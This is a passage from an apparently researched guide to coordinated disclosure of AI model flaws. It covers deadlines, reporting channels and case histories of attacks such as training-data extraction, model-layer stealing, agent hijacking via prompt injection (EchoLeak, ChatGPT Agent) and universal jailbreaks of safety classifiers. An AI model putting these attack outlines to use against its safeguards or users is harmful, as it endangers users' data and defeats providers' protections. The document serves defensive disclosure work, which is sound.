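Treating the finding as two flaws makes more sense. The model's tendency to invent packages is a behavioural flaw, and the finder can publish the rates without a long embargo. Each open name that models repeatedly recommend is closer to a security vulnerability, and the registry should hear about it before the public does. This works for a short list like the one Churilov sent to PyPI, but no registry could sensibly review all 205,474 names in the 2024 study one by one.

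### What the deadlines apply to

Transluce's 60-day deadline is within the range used in software security, but the deadlines cover different things. The CERT/CC figure is the one Google cited in 2015.

| Organisation | What the deadline covers | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Software vulnerabilities that it reports to vendors | 90 days, falling to 60 on February 2, 2027, and 30 on January 3, 2028 |
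| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities that it coordinates | 45 days |
| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in publicly available AI systems | Generally no more than 60 days |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities that it finds in other people's software and reports from January 1, 2027 | 30 days if critical or high in severity, otherwise 45, or sooner if a patch comes out |

Project Zero now publishes a vulnerability's details on day 90, no matter how early the vendor releases a patch. Previously, if a vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing, so that users could install it. A patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, and a patch on day 83 led to publication on day 113. Silvanovich explains that attackers can use language models to work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days created "a false sense of secrecy".

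Project Zero is shortening the deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed bugs. They also feared that companies would fix bugs reported by Project Zero before worse ones reported by others, or would decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes the company's move to a 30-day deadline. Reports made before January 2027 keep the previous 90-day deadline. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already exploiting the bug, the target is seven days, which can be extended by another seven. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the case to an outside coordinator and to publish when the original deadline expires.

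Anthropic and Project Zero disagree on two points. Anthropic still generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, a kind of delay that Silvanovich has abandoned as useless. Anthropic also gives maintainers less time to fix serious bugs, whereas Silvanovich applies one deadline to everything her team reports, because attackers are no likelier to find a severe bug than a minor one. She is right about the likelihood, but attackers can do more damage with a severe bug, so Anthropic has a reason to hurry serious repairs, especially when a small project has more reports than it can handle.

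Anthropic's deadlines generally do not cover flaws that outsiders report to it, and it has set itself no deadline for those. A finder therefore cannot cite the 30-day rule as a promise, but she can point out that Anthropic considers 30 days reasonable for a volunteer maintaining open-source software.

### The dispute over embargoes

Embargoes rest on the assumption that attackers will not find the flaw on their own before the fix is ready. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that this is no longer true of software. He writes that open-source maintainers are free to ignore most of what strangers send them, but they made an exception for vulnerability reports. The finder offered a rare insight and kept it secret until users were safe, and in return maintainers answered promptly and gave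 the finder credit.

Valsorda thinks language models have made both the insight and the secrecy much less valuable, because maintainers and attackers can both run a model and find the same bugs. The hard part now is deciding which suspected bugs are real, and strangers can't help much with that because their reports contain about as many false alarms as a model's output. In June 2026 he conceded that not everyone could use the best models yet, but he expected open ones to catch up within one to three months. He seems uncomfortable with his own conclusion, since days earlier he had thought the software project curl was going too far when it stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month.

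Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relays a case in which an attacker would not have needed a report. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used AI agents to find an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and could have used it well before the public patch. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, commented that such speed appears incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. The case weakens the usual compromise of announcing that a vulnerability exists while withholding the details, although it is one expert's experience and a less skilled person might have failed with the same hint.

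A larger case supports the same conclusion. Researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on. Another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI drew up a plan after the two-month response, and warns in it that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability" (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

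OpenAI nevertheless kept the embargo, with more people inside it at each stage:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the bug, then build and test a fix.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies, get a head start.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers inform more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

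The maintainers decide who hears early, and each participant gets only the details its work requires. They would reconsider the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, or repairs stalled. OpenAI is still asking maintainers and others how long the secrecy should last.

*Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) defends the older approach on behalf of Red Hat, a company that distributes Linux. It argues that AI's speed in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities cannot override the need for a process that depends on people and trust. Figures from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard lend this some support. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or about one in eight. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not have heard about every patch. But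 models have evidently found bugs faster than people have fixed them, and a shorter deadline does not by itself provide more people to fix them.

Valsorda and Fox disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Valsorda makes an exception for finders whom the maintainers already trust, because those finders can help decide which bugs are real. Silvanovich, whose position is between theirs, argues that attackers are now more likely to find a bug during the embargo, but that delay still has some short-term benefits. The value of an embargo thus depends on how far attackers' tools lag behind the finder's. The lag may be months if the finder used a model that few others can use, and close to zero if the model is public.

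### How far the arguments apply to flaws in models

These arguments all concern software bugs, which attackers can often look for in a private copy of the code for as long as they like. To find a jailbreak in a commercial model, they usually have to send their attempts to the provider's machines, where the provider may notice and close their accounts. This makes independent discovery harder, so keeping a flaw secret is more useful than it is for open-source software. Open-weight models lack this protection because anyone can test a downloaded copy unobserved.

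Even so, attackers can find some jailbreaks without much insight. Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques already public. A provider of such a model should assume that others will find some of these jailbreaks during an embargo. The older reasoning still holds fairly well for a technique that took an expert months to develop.

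Silvanovich's point about patches applies only weakly to a model on the provider's own servers, because the provider changes the model or its filters without giving anyone a patch to study. An attacker who already has a jailbreak will notice when it stops working, but he does not learn how to build one he never had. Users also have nothing to install, so they don't need an extra 30 days after the fix. A finder may still have to hold back some details even then, because a slightly altered version of the jailbreak may get past the fix.

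Valsorda's claim that insight is now easy to obtain is less convincing for behavioural flaws. Testing a suspected software bug shows whether it is real. To show that a model manipulates lonely users, a finder must define manipulation, choose a fair sample of conversations and compare the results with a baseline. Models can help with this work, but a provider facing an awkward finding can dispute every step. An outsider's careful measurements may therefore be valuable, even though there is little reason to keep them secret.

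Fox's emphasis on trust may matter more for models than for software, since people have to agree on whether the behaviour is a flaw before they can agree on a deadline. Valsorda notes that the old bargain implicitly included a promise not to go after people who found flaws, and he thinks open-source researchers no longer need to worry about this. People who test commercial models still do, because the legal protections that providers offer them are uneven. A provider that wants them to stay silent for several weeks can offer legal protection in return, as well as a prompt reply and public credit.

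The risk from hallucinated packages has been public since Lanyado's warning in 2023, and anyone can produce a list of names by asking a model enough programming questions. An attacker's list would not exactly match the finder's, but he would probably also find the names that several models repeat, which matter most. Keeping the list secret for 60 days would protect nobody unless the registry used the time to block the names. The finder should therefore send the list to the registry as soon as she has checked it.

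## Choosing recipients and writing the report

Many AI researchers do not know how to get a report to the people who should hear about a flaw first. Longpre and colleagues, who presented FLARE-AI at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, spoke to researchers who did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one to use. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. This is one reason many jailbreaks end up on social media, where attackers can read them as soon as the provider does.

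### Five problems with the existing channels

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security coordinators, incident databases and similar bodies. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, some of whom tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found. They describe five problems:

1. Channels are hard to find and their rules are unclear. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, nine have a way to make a flaw public and eight coordinate with other organisations, but researchers struggled to find this out.
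2. Systems accept different flaws and classify them differently. Some take only vulnerabilities and others only incidents, and their categories of harm do not match.
3. Forms vary widely in what they collect. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while MITRE's form for attacks on AI systems has 53. People are more likely to complete a short form, but the recipient may then lack the details needed to reproduce the flaw.
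4. Recipients rarely pass reports on to others who need them, and those who do have no common format that a computer can read.
5. Almost no system gives guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess. Only the AI Incident Database's form had any for sexual imagery of children.

Recipients also said they needed to know whether a flaw was already public, or soon would be, to decide which reports to handle first. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms have a field for this. Anthropic's form had none, although Anthropic asks finders in its 2025 policy to state any plans to publish. A finder should include this information even if the form has no field for it.

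The survey is somewhat out of date. Longpre and colleagues looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic has since closed the programme they examined and moved reporting to its public bounty. The old form was one of the three that allowed anonymity, so a finder who needs to stay anonymous should check whether the new one also allows it.

### Where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take reports

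All three companies pay for software flaws, but pay for flaws in their models' behaviour only in special cases. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the new maximum for an exceptional critical finding. Someone who reports hallucinated packages has to use a different channel.

| Provider | Software and infrastructure | Jailbreaks | Hallucinations |
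|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty | Private bounty for biological risks; online form for others | Online form |
| Anthropic | Public bounty | Separate channels for biological and cyber jailbreaks; email for others | Email |
| Google | Bug bounties | Feedback function in the product | Feedback function in the product |

OpenAI has two public bounties, one for security and one for safety. The July 2024 rules for the security bounty excluded problems with a model's answers unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covered. A hallucinated package would not qualify, because it endangers the developer's computer rather than OpenAI's services. The newer safety bounty covers hijacked agents, account abuse and leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information. OpenAI says the two bounty teams may pass reports to each other, so a finder who picks the wrong bounty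 should lose little time.

The 2024 rules direct jailbreaks and hallucinations to an online form. They also give an email address for research papers on model safety, which OpenAI may reward in "very limited cases". A paper presents a large set of measurements better than a form designed for complaints about individual answers. OpenAI (2025) gives the same address for questions about CVE numbers, so the mailbox was still in use in November 2025.

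Anthropic's 2025 policy and its 2026 bounty rules give different email addresses for reporting problems with a model's behaviour, so a finder should use the one in the 2026 rules. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a separate form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats, and the company opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks.

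Google wants people to report bad answers through the product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this records details such as the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the problem. That is a good reason to use it when one conversation has gone wrong, but a much less convincing one when a finder has measured an error rate over thousands of requests through the API, the interface that lets programs use a model directly. Google's AI bounty does not cover content issues such as hallucinations, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

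It is less clear whether the bounty covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the bounty's exclusions, but Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* may explain this disagreement, since they excluded bad content that users generate in their own sessions but covered some injections that affect other people. A finder who can show that an injection changes a victim's account or leaks the victim's data should therefore try the bounty.

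Channels can also close without much warning. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty in October, after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic reserves the right to close false or theoretical reports that come from scanners or AI. It wants finders to validate each vulnerability themselves and include a working proof of concept. For a hallucinated package, the prompt and the model's answers can serve as proof because they let the provider reproduce the mistake, so the finder doesn't need to register the package name.

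### Going through CERT/CC

A provider normally deals only with its own products. OpenAI, for example, says it will not disclose a report outside the company and "relevant partners". If a flaw affects many products, a coordinator can help notify the other companies.

CERT/CC handles such cases on a platform called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Its form has up to 29 fields, 13 of them required, and people can use it to report flaws in any company's products anonymously. Staff from CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team at the same institute review the report. According to Carnegie Mellon University, if they take the case, they can also involve companies that build products on the affected models, assign CVE numbers and publish vulnerability notes to warn users.

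Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, points out that a person who finds a problem in one model usually doesn't check whether other vendors' models have it too. CERT/CC can check more easily, and it can contact companies the finder has never heard of. This is particularly useful for models, because the public often can't tell which model a product uses.

The CVE system doesn't suit hallucinations well. OpenAI assigns CVE numbers for its own products, but its policy excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks, and it generally doesn't number problems on its own servers. A vulnerability note seems a more realistic outcome for package hallucination. CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities, so the finder should start with what an attacker could do with the invented package names and give the error rate as supporting evidence.

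### Sending one report to several recipients

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. With their system, FLARE-AI, the finder fills in one form and chooses who should get the report.

The first three questions on the form are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual imagery of children. If it does, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Someone reporting package hallucination would probably answer no to the first question, since researchers have not traced an infection to a model's advice. She would answer yes to the second, and the form would treat the flaw as a vulnerability.

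The form requires only six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, its effects and the time. Contact details are optional, and finders who want to give more can fill in up to 30 fields. This was a compromise, because the finders Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted a short form and the companies wanted a detailed one. The finders also objected to the label "Policy violations" because it sounded like a confession, so it was changed to "Potential policy violations".

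FLARE-AI then produces a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read and sort. The finder can download the file and send it herself, or select recipients from a list. Longpre and colleagues describe a system that can deliver reports to dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but most of these connections were not working when FLARE-AI launched in July 2026. Zhu and colleagues call it a demo and say that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. VINCE is one of the channels FLARE-AI connects to. The finder should assume that she has to send the file herself to everyone else on the list.

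She should also check the list of recipients before sending anything, because FLARE-AI preselects them based on her answers and can include public incident databases. Sending a security vulnerability to several places at once may also break a provider's rules. Anthropic requires written confirmation before disclosure to third parties as well as to the public. It is unclear whether a coordinator counts as a third party, so a finder who wants the bounty's legal protection should ask first.

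Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave that for future research, and their evidence so far is mainly feedback from people who tried or discussed the prototypes. The tool also makes it easy to send a bad report to twelve companies at once, which Google's experience with automated reports suggests could be a problem. A standard format should help recipients spot duplicates and incomplete reports, but someone still has to check whether the flaw is real.

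### The danger of collecting unfixed flaws

A central collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to attackers, so Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI not to store reports centrally. The finder can create a report without leaving a copy on the server.

This removes the most obvious target, but every recipient still keeps a copy, and a coordinator that takes many cases will build up its own collection. The paper also describes interfaces that would let recipients search for reports and export them in bulk, which seem to require someone to store the reports. If the project adds these features, it will need to explain where the reports are stored and who can read them.

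An earlier proposal from much the same group would have concentrated more information in one place. Longpre and Appel describe a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive standard reports, pass them to data suppliers, developers, companies that host models, and government agencies, and tell the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the embargo and help handle requests to extend it.

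Under FLARE-AI, the finder chooses the recipients and negotiates any embargo, unless a coordinator takes the case. This made FLARE-AI easier to launch, because no company had to accept an outside body's decisions. But if providers ask for different publication dates, FLARE-AI offers no way to resolve the disagreement. A coordination center could propose one date for everyone, though it would have to hold the details of unfixed flaws in the meantime, and providers would have to respect its decisions. CERT/CC already does much of this for software, so expanding its work on AI might be more practical than creating a new body.

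### What a good report contains

The table shows how a finder might report package hallucination to OpenAI, using the results that Churilov published for one of the company's models.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | The model recommends packages that do not exist, and attackers could register some of the names |
| Model and version | GPT-5.4-mini, version dated March 17, 2026 |
| Access route | OpenAI's API, without tools for looking packages up |
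| Dates | April 22–28, 2026 |
| Settings | Minimal reasoning effort, otherwise the defaults |
| Test | 39,969 programming prompts in Python and JavaScript, one answer to each |
| Error rate | 5.02% of packages named; 2.15% of answers (95% interval about 2.0% to 2.3%) |
| Refusals | 31.51% of prompts |
| Rate of reproduction | Not measured, since each prompt ran only once |
| Expected behaviour | The model names only packages that exist, or says that it is unsure |
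| Affected parties | Developers who install the packages; PyPI and npm; Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, whose models produce some of the same names |
| Already informed | PyPI and Socket, on April 29, 2026 |
| Publication plans | The rates and method on a stated date, without any names that someone could register |

Churilov's study shows how easily these details can go wrong. DeepSeek's API uses a general name that can refer to different models over time. Churilov intended to test DeepSeek V3.2, but responses from the same period carried a different model's identifier, so the model may have changed during the test or soon afterwards. A finder should save the identifier returned with each answer as well as the name she requested.

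The settings need the same care. Earlier versions of the paper partly attributed a low error rate in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to extended thinking, a setting that gives the model more time to reason. Churilov later discovered that extended thinking was never on during the test. If a finder had reported the wrong setting to Anthropic, its staff might have failed to reproduce the result and dismissed the report.

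The access route matters because a company may offer the same model through a website, an API and other companies' products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they needed to know which route a finder had used, and sometimes the finder's country, because their legal duties vary. An assistant that looks up packages before answering could have a much lower error rate than the same model tested directly through the API.

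Of the five models in Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate as a share of packages named but the lowest as a share of answers, because it declined or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. A finder should report both rates along with the refusals, so that neither she nor the provider can choose only the more convenient figure.

The finder should pick some prompts that produced an invented name and run each one repeatedly under the same settings, because even a precise error rate does not identify which prompts the provider should try. Spracklen and colleagues ran theirs ten more times, which would be enough for a first report. "This prompt produced the same invented name in nine of ten runs" is much more useful to an engineer than an average over 40,000 prompts. The finder should also repeat a small sample on the provider's current model, because staff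 may have little interest in a flaw that affects only an old one.

Longpre and Appel recommend this kind of statistical evidence for any flaw in a model's answers, but it is optional in FLARE-AI. Requiring this evidence for hallucinations would be reasonable.

The finder can suggest a cause, but should label it as a guess. Academics consulted for FLARE-AI pointed out that outsiders usually can't tell whether training data, user feedback or hidden instructions caused a problem. They also persuaded Longpre and colleagues to ask separately about harm to individuals and harm to society. With package hallucination, for example, any one answer presumably has a small chance of leading to an infection, but a great many developers use these models.

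OpenAI and Anthropic both deny legal protection to people who make threats or attach conditions to a report. A finder who plans to publish should therefore give the date as information and avoid anything that sounds like an offer to stay silent for payment.

### Dividing the report among its recipients

The recipients of a report on package hallucination need different information. Each provider needs the prompts, settings and answers for its own model, and a note that other companies' models make the same mistake. The registries need to know which names are still unregistered and how often models suggest them, but they don't need the prompts. CERT/CC can start with a summary of the flaw and a list of who has already heard about it. It can then help find the makers of coding assistants built on the affected models, who could add a check before their products install anything.

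The finder should keep the names in a separate file and leave them out of the report she sends to everyone. She can wait for the published version before submitting to incident databases, unless somebody has already been harmed.

Churilov told PyPI and Socket in April 2026, and in November still described sending each provider its own results as a future step. Churilov had good reason to contact them first, but could have told the providers at about the same time. The providers' staff could read the paper from May, but without the individual answers they could not easily check what their own models had done.

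Churilov never found a suitable channel at npm, whose security mailbox was closed to outsiders. A finder in the same position could ask CERT/CC to contact npm's owner, GitHub, and should list the failed attempts in her report so that CERT/CC doesn't repeat them.

She should also keep a list of everyone who has received the names, so that she can tell them if the names leak. Churilov accidentally made the names public on April 30, the day after sending them to PyPI and Socket, and discovered the mistake on July 23. Churilov informed Socket, but did not tell PyPI, the only recipient that could have blocked the Python names, until November 7. For more than three months, PyPI's staff did not know they had a reason to hurry.

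## What providers do with reports, and what to do when no fix comes

A provider that receives a report may fix the flaw, make it harder to exploit, reject the report or never reply. Most public information about these responses comes from finders and providers who chose to write about them, so the best and worst responses are probably overrepresented. Still, enough of the cases have dates to compare how long each stage took.

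### Two early cases

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to repeat more than ten thousand passages of its training data for about $200. They discovered the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30, and waited 90 days before publishing in November.

The embargo protected the explanation of the flaw more than the technique. In early August, before OpenAI had the report, several other people came across the same behaviour, and at least one of them posted about it on Twitter. They did not realise that the odd text was training data. By November Nasr and colleagues thought it was safe to publish, though they did not consider the underlying problem solved. They warned developers not to use language models for privacy-sensitive purposes without extreme safeguards.

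In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer of two OpenAI models through the company's ordinary interface for less than $20. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the layers, confirmed the result with the company and deleted the data. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and several that were not, in case a variant worked there. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

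Few finders can expect such cooperation. Most of this team worked at Google DeepMind and one member at OpenAI, so they knew whom to ask. The flaw also threatened something the companies wanted to protect for their own sake. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Nine in ten of the policies that mentioned model theft accepted reports of it, compared with one in seven of those that mentioned hallucination.

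### Fixes in one day and in five months

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's staff at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its blog post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 12, 2025), which gives no CVE number.

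OpenAI has fixed other flaws in its agents quickly too. The security company Aurascape says it reported one on August 4, 2025, and that OpenAI confirmed it the same day and patched it within two weeks. This account comes from a press release that also advertises Aurascape's own protection, but the dates are specific and OpenAI could easily have disputed them. Researchers at Radware found that ChatGPT's Deep Research tool could expose data from a user's Gmail account. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaw on September 3, and the finding became public on September 18, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

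Microsoft took much longer over EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that could give an outsider a company's confidential data without any action by the user. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, gives most of the dates:

- **January 2025:** Aim Security discovers the flaw and contacts Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft attempts a first fix.
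- **May:** Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw. It finished the patch the same month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.
- **June 11:** Aim publishes.

Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, called the delay very long for a flaw of this kind. He attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, saying it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem. CAISI's findings may have been quicker to deal with because they included conventional software vulnerabilities, and fixing any one flaw in a chained attack can stop the whole attack.

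EchoLeak received a public identifier, CVE-2025-32711, and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Customers had nothing to install, and the public record at GCVE has a dash in place of the affected version. The identifier is still useful because customers can cite it when asking Microsoft what happened, and makers of similar products can look it up. OpenAI could have assigned identifiers to the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in the same way.

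### Partial mitigations

The UK AI Security Institute spent the summer of 2025 looking for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI triaged more than a dozen of the institute's reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to correct how it enforced its policies, and others to further train the classifiers that screen conversations. By the end, testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but doing so took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI expects that it would notice and ban an ordinary attacker before they found one.

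The same two institutes tested Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes patches for some of the weaknesses they found. For one universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that one exploit. Restructuring is probably the best response to a serious jailbreak, but a finder can't easily set a deadline for it.

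These accounts come from the companies. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that announces CAISI's work, and UK AISI both confirm the collaboration but refer readers to the companies' posts for the improvements. The testers also had advantages that other finders lack, including access to unreleased safeguards, internal documents and frequent meetings with technical staff. That access is not guaranteed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026, so anything it finds will come too late to change the safeguards the model launched with.

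*Whisper Leak* (2025) showed that someone watching encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot could often tell whether the conversation was about a chosen topic. The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025 and published in November. According to the paper, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections in that time, while other providers declined to act and several did not answer.

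The finders then tested one of these protections on a model hosted by Microsoft. On their measure of the attack's accuracy, where 100% is perfect, the score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They still judged that the attack was probably no longer a practical risk with current techniques, though better ones could change this, because an eavesdropper looking for a rare topic among thousands of conversations needs very high accuracy. A provider could fairly call the flaw mitigated while a finder fairly says that it still exists, so the two should agree on the wording before publication, or at least publish the figure.

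### Ten replies about invented names

Most refusals stay private, but *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) printed the replies its researchers received after reporting a flaw to eleven organisations. The flaw is closely related to package hallucination: AI agents fetch add-ons or code under names that models have got wrong.

| Recipient | Product | Reply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Code hosting | February 4: not a security risk, since anyone may create a project under a free name |
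| Cline | Coding assistant | March 4: will consider warnings or other guardrails |
| Cursor | Coding assistant | March 23: ineligible for a bounty, which excludes prompt injection |
| Google | Models and coding tools | April 22: filed a bug with the product team, which will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | Models | May 6: the content of a model's answers is out of scope |
| OpenClaw | AI assistant | May 6: out of scope, because a trusted user installs the add-on |
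| Anthropic | Models | May 7: hallucinations and other companies' products are out of scope |
| xAI | Models | May 7: model issues are out of scope and belong with the safety team |
| ClawHub | Marketplace for add-ons | May 16: agrees there is a risk and is evaluating several changes |
| NanoClaw | AI assistant | May 23: not a vulnerability, because the damage stays in an isolated environment |
| ZeroClaw | AI assistant | No reply to a report sent on May 15 |

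None of the eleven announced a fix. Most of the refusals are defensible individually. GitHub is right that nobody broke into GitHub, and Anthropic doesn't control assistants that other companies build on its models. But together, the replies leave it unclear who will protect users. GitHub attributed the risk to the models and agents, Anthropic pointed to third-party products, and OpenClaw put the responsibility on the user who installs the add-on.

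Anthropic cited its exclusions for both hallucinations and dependency hijacking, so a report about invented package names would probably get the same answer. It referred the researchers to a mailbox for model behaviour, but they had received no reply when they wrote up the case. xAI's safety team replied on May 19 with what looks like a standard acknowledgement. The researchers also told security engineers at OpenAI directly, which is sensible when a bounty's rules exclude a flaw for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is.

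After this kind of refusal, a flaw is unlikely to get a public CVE identifier. OpenClaw told the researchers that prompt injection attacks are "not CVE-class" unless they also defeat a separate protection.

ClawHub gave the most promising reply. Like PyPI, it controls who can register a name. It argued that an attacker would also have to get malicious code past its checks, but it was considering reserving risky names and examining near-copies of existing names more closely. It could do both without waiting for any model to improve.

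### Silence

*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how three providers responded in 2026 to reports of a jailbreak that affected several companies' models. OpenAI replied within days, thanked the finders and passed the findings to the responsible teams. Google never replied. The finders wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again on May 20 but received no meaningful feedback, so they approached individual safety researchers whose addresses were listed on Anthropic's papers. These researchers promised to circulate the report.

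By contrast, Anthropic had kept daily communication channels open with the government testers during critical phases. Volume may partly explain the difference, since a company that receives many doubtful reports from strangers will answer some good ones late or not at all. The finders also said they could find no other channel for jailbreaks at Anthropic, which now has separate ones for biological and cyber jailbreaks. If their jailbreak belonged in one of those, they might have had an answer sooner.

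When a provider doesn't reply, finders can't tell whether staff are working on the flaw, have rejected it or never saw the message, so it's worth trying another channel before treating the silence as a refusal. Two or three weeks is long enough to wait for a first reply. Anthropic gives software maintainers about that long before it turns to a coordinator.

### Package hallucination

Spracklen and colleagues disclosed their research to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. All four said they would take it into consideration for future models, but Spracklen and colleagues report no date, target or interim measure from any of them.

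This answer was reasonable in not promising a fix by a certain date, because the researchers say that even the best current techniques cannot completely eliminate hallucinations. But outsiders can't check whether a company has considered the research. Even if its next model invents fewer packages, they can't tell whether the report helped, and if the model invents just as many, the company can still say that it considered the research. In 2026, commercial models were inventing packages at about the same rate as two years earlier.

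The report is unlikely to get a CVE number either, so the finder can make a more modest request, such as asking the provider to run her prompts on its next model and tell her the error rate. If it refuses, she can run the test again herself. Churilov's study did roughly this for OpenAI and DeepSeek, two of the four companies that Spracklen and colleagues had contacted, so readers did not have to rely on either company's word.

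None of the four companies had announced a fix, so Spracklen and colleagues had little reason to delay publishing their error rates. They published the rates but withheld the list of names.

### Measured response rates and times

Nobody appears to have measured how often or how quickly AI providers fix the model flaws that outsiders report, but Piao and colleagues studied what companies promise. Of the 264 companies they examined, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reports, and only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI. Of those 48 policies, 65% gave a timeline for responding, compared with 31% of the policies that did not mention AI. The timeline figures overstate what a finder can expect, since a company may miss its own deadlines or promise a response but not a repair.

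The policies are more useful for predicting refusals. The companies that excluded some AI flaws gave these reasons:

| Reason for exclusion | Companies |
|---|---|
| No demonstrable security impact | 8 |
| The model is behaving as expected | 7 |
| Nobody can reproduce the behaviour consistently | 5 |
| The risk is low | 4 |
| The company cannot patch it | 2 |

A finder can deal with some of these objections in her report. She can run repeated trials to show that the behaviour is reproducible, and use test accounts to demonstrate a security impact. She can do much less if the company regards the behaviour as normal. Jailbreaks were accepted at only a slightly higher rate than hallucinations, with three acceptances in eleven mentions. Piao and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which researchers reported an attack on several commercial language systems but got little response, and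 most of the providers didn't fix it at the time.

Repair times for ordinary software offer a baseline. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how language models have affected vulnerability research, reports that Google's Chrome browser took a median of 44 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. Chrome has a large security staff and its bugs have definite repairs, so these times are closer to the best case than to what someone reporting a jailbreak should expect.

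The same survey found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that finders reported in bulk. The share was already that low before language models, so AI-written reports are not the original cause. AI providers have more staff than most maintainers, but they may still leave most flaws unfixed if someone reports hundreds of hallucinations separately. One checked report with a measured error rate has a better chance of leading to a fix.

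### The options after the deadline

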